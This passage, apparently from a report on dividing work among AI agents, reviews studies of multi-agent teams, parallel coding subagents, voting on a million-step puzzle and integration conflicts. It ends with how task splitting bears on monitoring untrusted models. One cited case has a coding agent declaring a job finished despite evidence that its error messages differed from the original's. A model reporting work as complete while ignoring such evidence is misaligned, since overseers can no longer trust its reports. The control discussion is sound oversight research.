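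The effect of dividing work depends far more on the kind of task than these question-answering results suggest. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six types of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, agents worked without contact, and a last step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents discussed the task, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some discussion. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as the single agent.

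The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kind of team.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Work in a command terminal | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
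| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another could study company filings, and a third could study the effects on operations, all without waiting for one another. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and didn't get far into any of them.

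The Minecraft tasks were often too short to divide. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. The recipe was available instantly and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs only used up the budget. Across all the tasks, the teams took between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent.

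Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this threshold is mixed. The threshold matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task type in software repair and terminal work. But on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, the best team of agents did slightly better. In the statistical model, the effect behind the threshold was no longer significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. The software and terminal results also rest on only 20 tasks per combination, so the small differences in them could be due to chance.

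Newer coding agents can decide when to hand work to subagents. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked such agents to build whole programs or libraries and scored the results with hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better.

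The gain was larger on hard tasks, but much of it came from extra checking rather than dividing the work. One task was to rebuild a database tool, and the agents could run the original to compare results. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. A single agent passed 75%, at a fraction of the team's cost, when it was told to try out the original first, record how the tool behaved, and check every recorded behaviour before finishing. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only two points. Newer models tend to check their own work for longer, which leaves less for subagents to add.

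Two findings support splitting the work. In very long runs, a single agent kept making small changes to the same code, and it made faster early progress when restarted periodically with an empty conversation. Teams also wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions. Such code would probably be easier for a monitor to check in pieces, though Lyu and colleagues didn't test this. Their subagents worked on the same files and could receive further instructions, so an overseer who kept the workers strictly apart might see a smaller gain or none.

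### A million steps

The most favourable case for task splitting is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the Towers of Hanoi experiment described in the first section. The puzzle had 20 discs and needed 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, a general strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move. The model returned one move and the new positions. The system repeated each call until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

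Let p be the chance that a single call gets a move right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. If the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s moves right is

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.999, taking the first answer each time would produce about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so reliability stays affordable even for very long tasks.

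Voting is cheap because the subtasks are tiny. If each call had to plan 10,000 moves, two calls would hardly ever produce the same correct sequence, and by the paper's formulas the whole job would cost more than 10,000 times as much. The method does little to speed up the work. Calls for the same move can run at the same time, but each move depends on the positions left by the one before, so at one second per move the puzzle would take 12 days.

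This success seems to conflict with the Minecraft results, which Kim and colleagues attribute to steps that depend on earlier steps. Each move in the Towers of Hanoi also depends on the one before, but the next worker can get everything it needs to know about the earlier moves from a short list of disc positions. The division into moves was also obvious, and each move had one right answer, which made votes easy to compare. In addition, the puzzle system could make at least three calls for every move, while the Minecraft teams had to share a single agent's budget.

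Most work lacks some of these features. The researchers gave the model its strategy, so they tested whether it could carry out a plan, not whether it could find one. Their paper leaves open whether some important tasks cannot be divided into such small steps, or would take too much computation to divide. Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers agree, which is harder for two versions of a paragraph than for two moves of a disc.

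### Parts that do not fit

In software, a short list of facts rarely captures everything about one part that matters to another. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One worker speeds it up by storing recent prices in a cache, and changes the existing update function so that it clears outdated prices from the cache. Another worker, who hasn't seen this change, adds a function that updates many prices at once directly in the database. Each change works alone, but together they let the service keep returning a price of 100 for an item that now costs 80.

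To study such failures, Xia and colleagues changed functions in Django, a widely used web framework, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old versions. They counted only failures that appeared when both changes were combined, which happened in 105 of 108 runs. When the model first received a short message describing the other change, 89 of the 108 runs avoided the problem. In a simpler set of tests, messages of about 130 tokens, which is very little shared context by the formula for reading costs, nearly eliminated the failures.

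These failure rates don't show how often parallel work goes wrong in practice, because the researchers built the conflicts in deliberately. They also tried pairs of real changes that Django's developers had reviewed and accepted, and found a failure in only one of 834 runs. The developers may already have made those changes compatible, so this rate is probably too low for work that nobody has reviewed. The messages also described finished changes, whereas workers who start at the same time could share only their plans, which may change.

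Fixing the conflicts afterwards is harder than preventing them. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents that didn't know about each other succeeded 51 to 54% of the time when their tasks were complementary, but only 10 to 16% when the tasks were contradictory. The ranges cover three ways of combining the work, and having a model reconcile the two versions was little better than joining them directly. With open-weight models, the best parallel arrangement succeeded 28% of the time on contradictory tasks, compared with 60% when one agent finished its work and handed it to the next. Working in sequence is slower, but an overseer who splits work to give the monitor small pieces may not need the speed.

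### Finding the right division

Dividing a task poorly can remove the benefit of splitting it, even if each worker is competent. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compared two ways of dividing a program among agents. Giving each agent separate files raised costs without improving the code. Grouping files that depended heavily on each other increased the number of tests passed and reduced both time and cost. On one task with 356 tests, a single agent passed 18 on average at a cost of $0.99, agents with separate files passed 22 at $1.30, and agents with grouped files passed 73 at $0.56. The results varied widely between runs, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than the exact numbers.

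The planner can also leave out things the workers need. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) lists several such failures among coding agents. In some cases, the main agent didn't pass on all the requirements. In another, subagents wrote related components without agreeing on how they should connect, and the first test of the combined program reported nine failures. One main agent declared a job finished after checking the program's normal output but not its error messages, although it had evidence that the error messages differed from the original's.

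Scheduling helps when the planner knows which parts of the program each worker will change. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a planner kept workers with overlapping parts from running at the same time, and made sure that code was ready before other workers had to build on it. The work combined cleanly in all nine test cases, up from one. But people had to specify in advance which parts each worker would change. The paper leaves open how to work this out automatically and how to revise the plan as the work changes.

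Much real work needs such revision. Suppose a company's payment system sometimes charges customers twice, and nobody knows why. A planner could assign one worker to the website, one to the database and one to the bank connection. If the cause is a delay between the database and the bank, it falls outside all three assignments, and each worker may correctly report that their own part works. The planner can't see how to divide the work sensibly until somebody has found the cause, and finding it is most of the job.

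Someone then has to divide the work again, which creates an oversight problem that ordinary teams don't have. The untrusted model has the most information about the work by then, but letting it choose the new division carries the same risk as letting it split its own output. A trusted model would be safer, but it may not understand the work well enough to divide it sensibly. A person could do it, but they would have to read much of what splitting was supposed to save them from reading.
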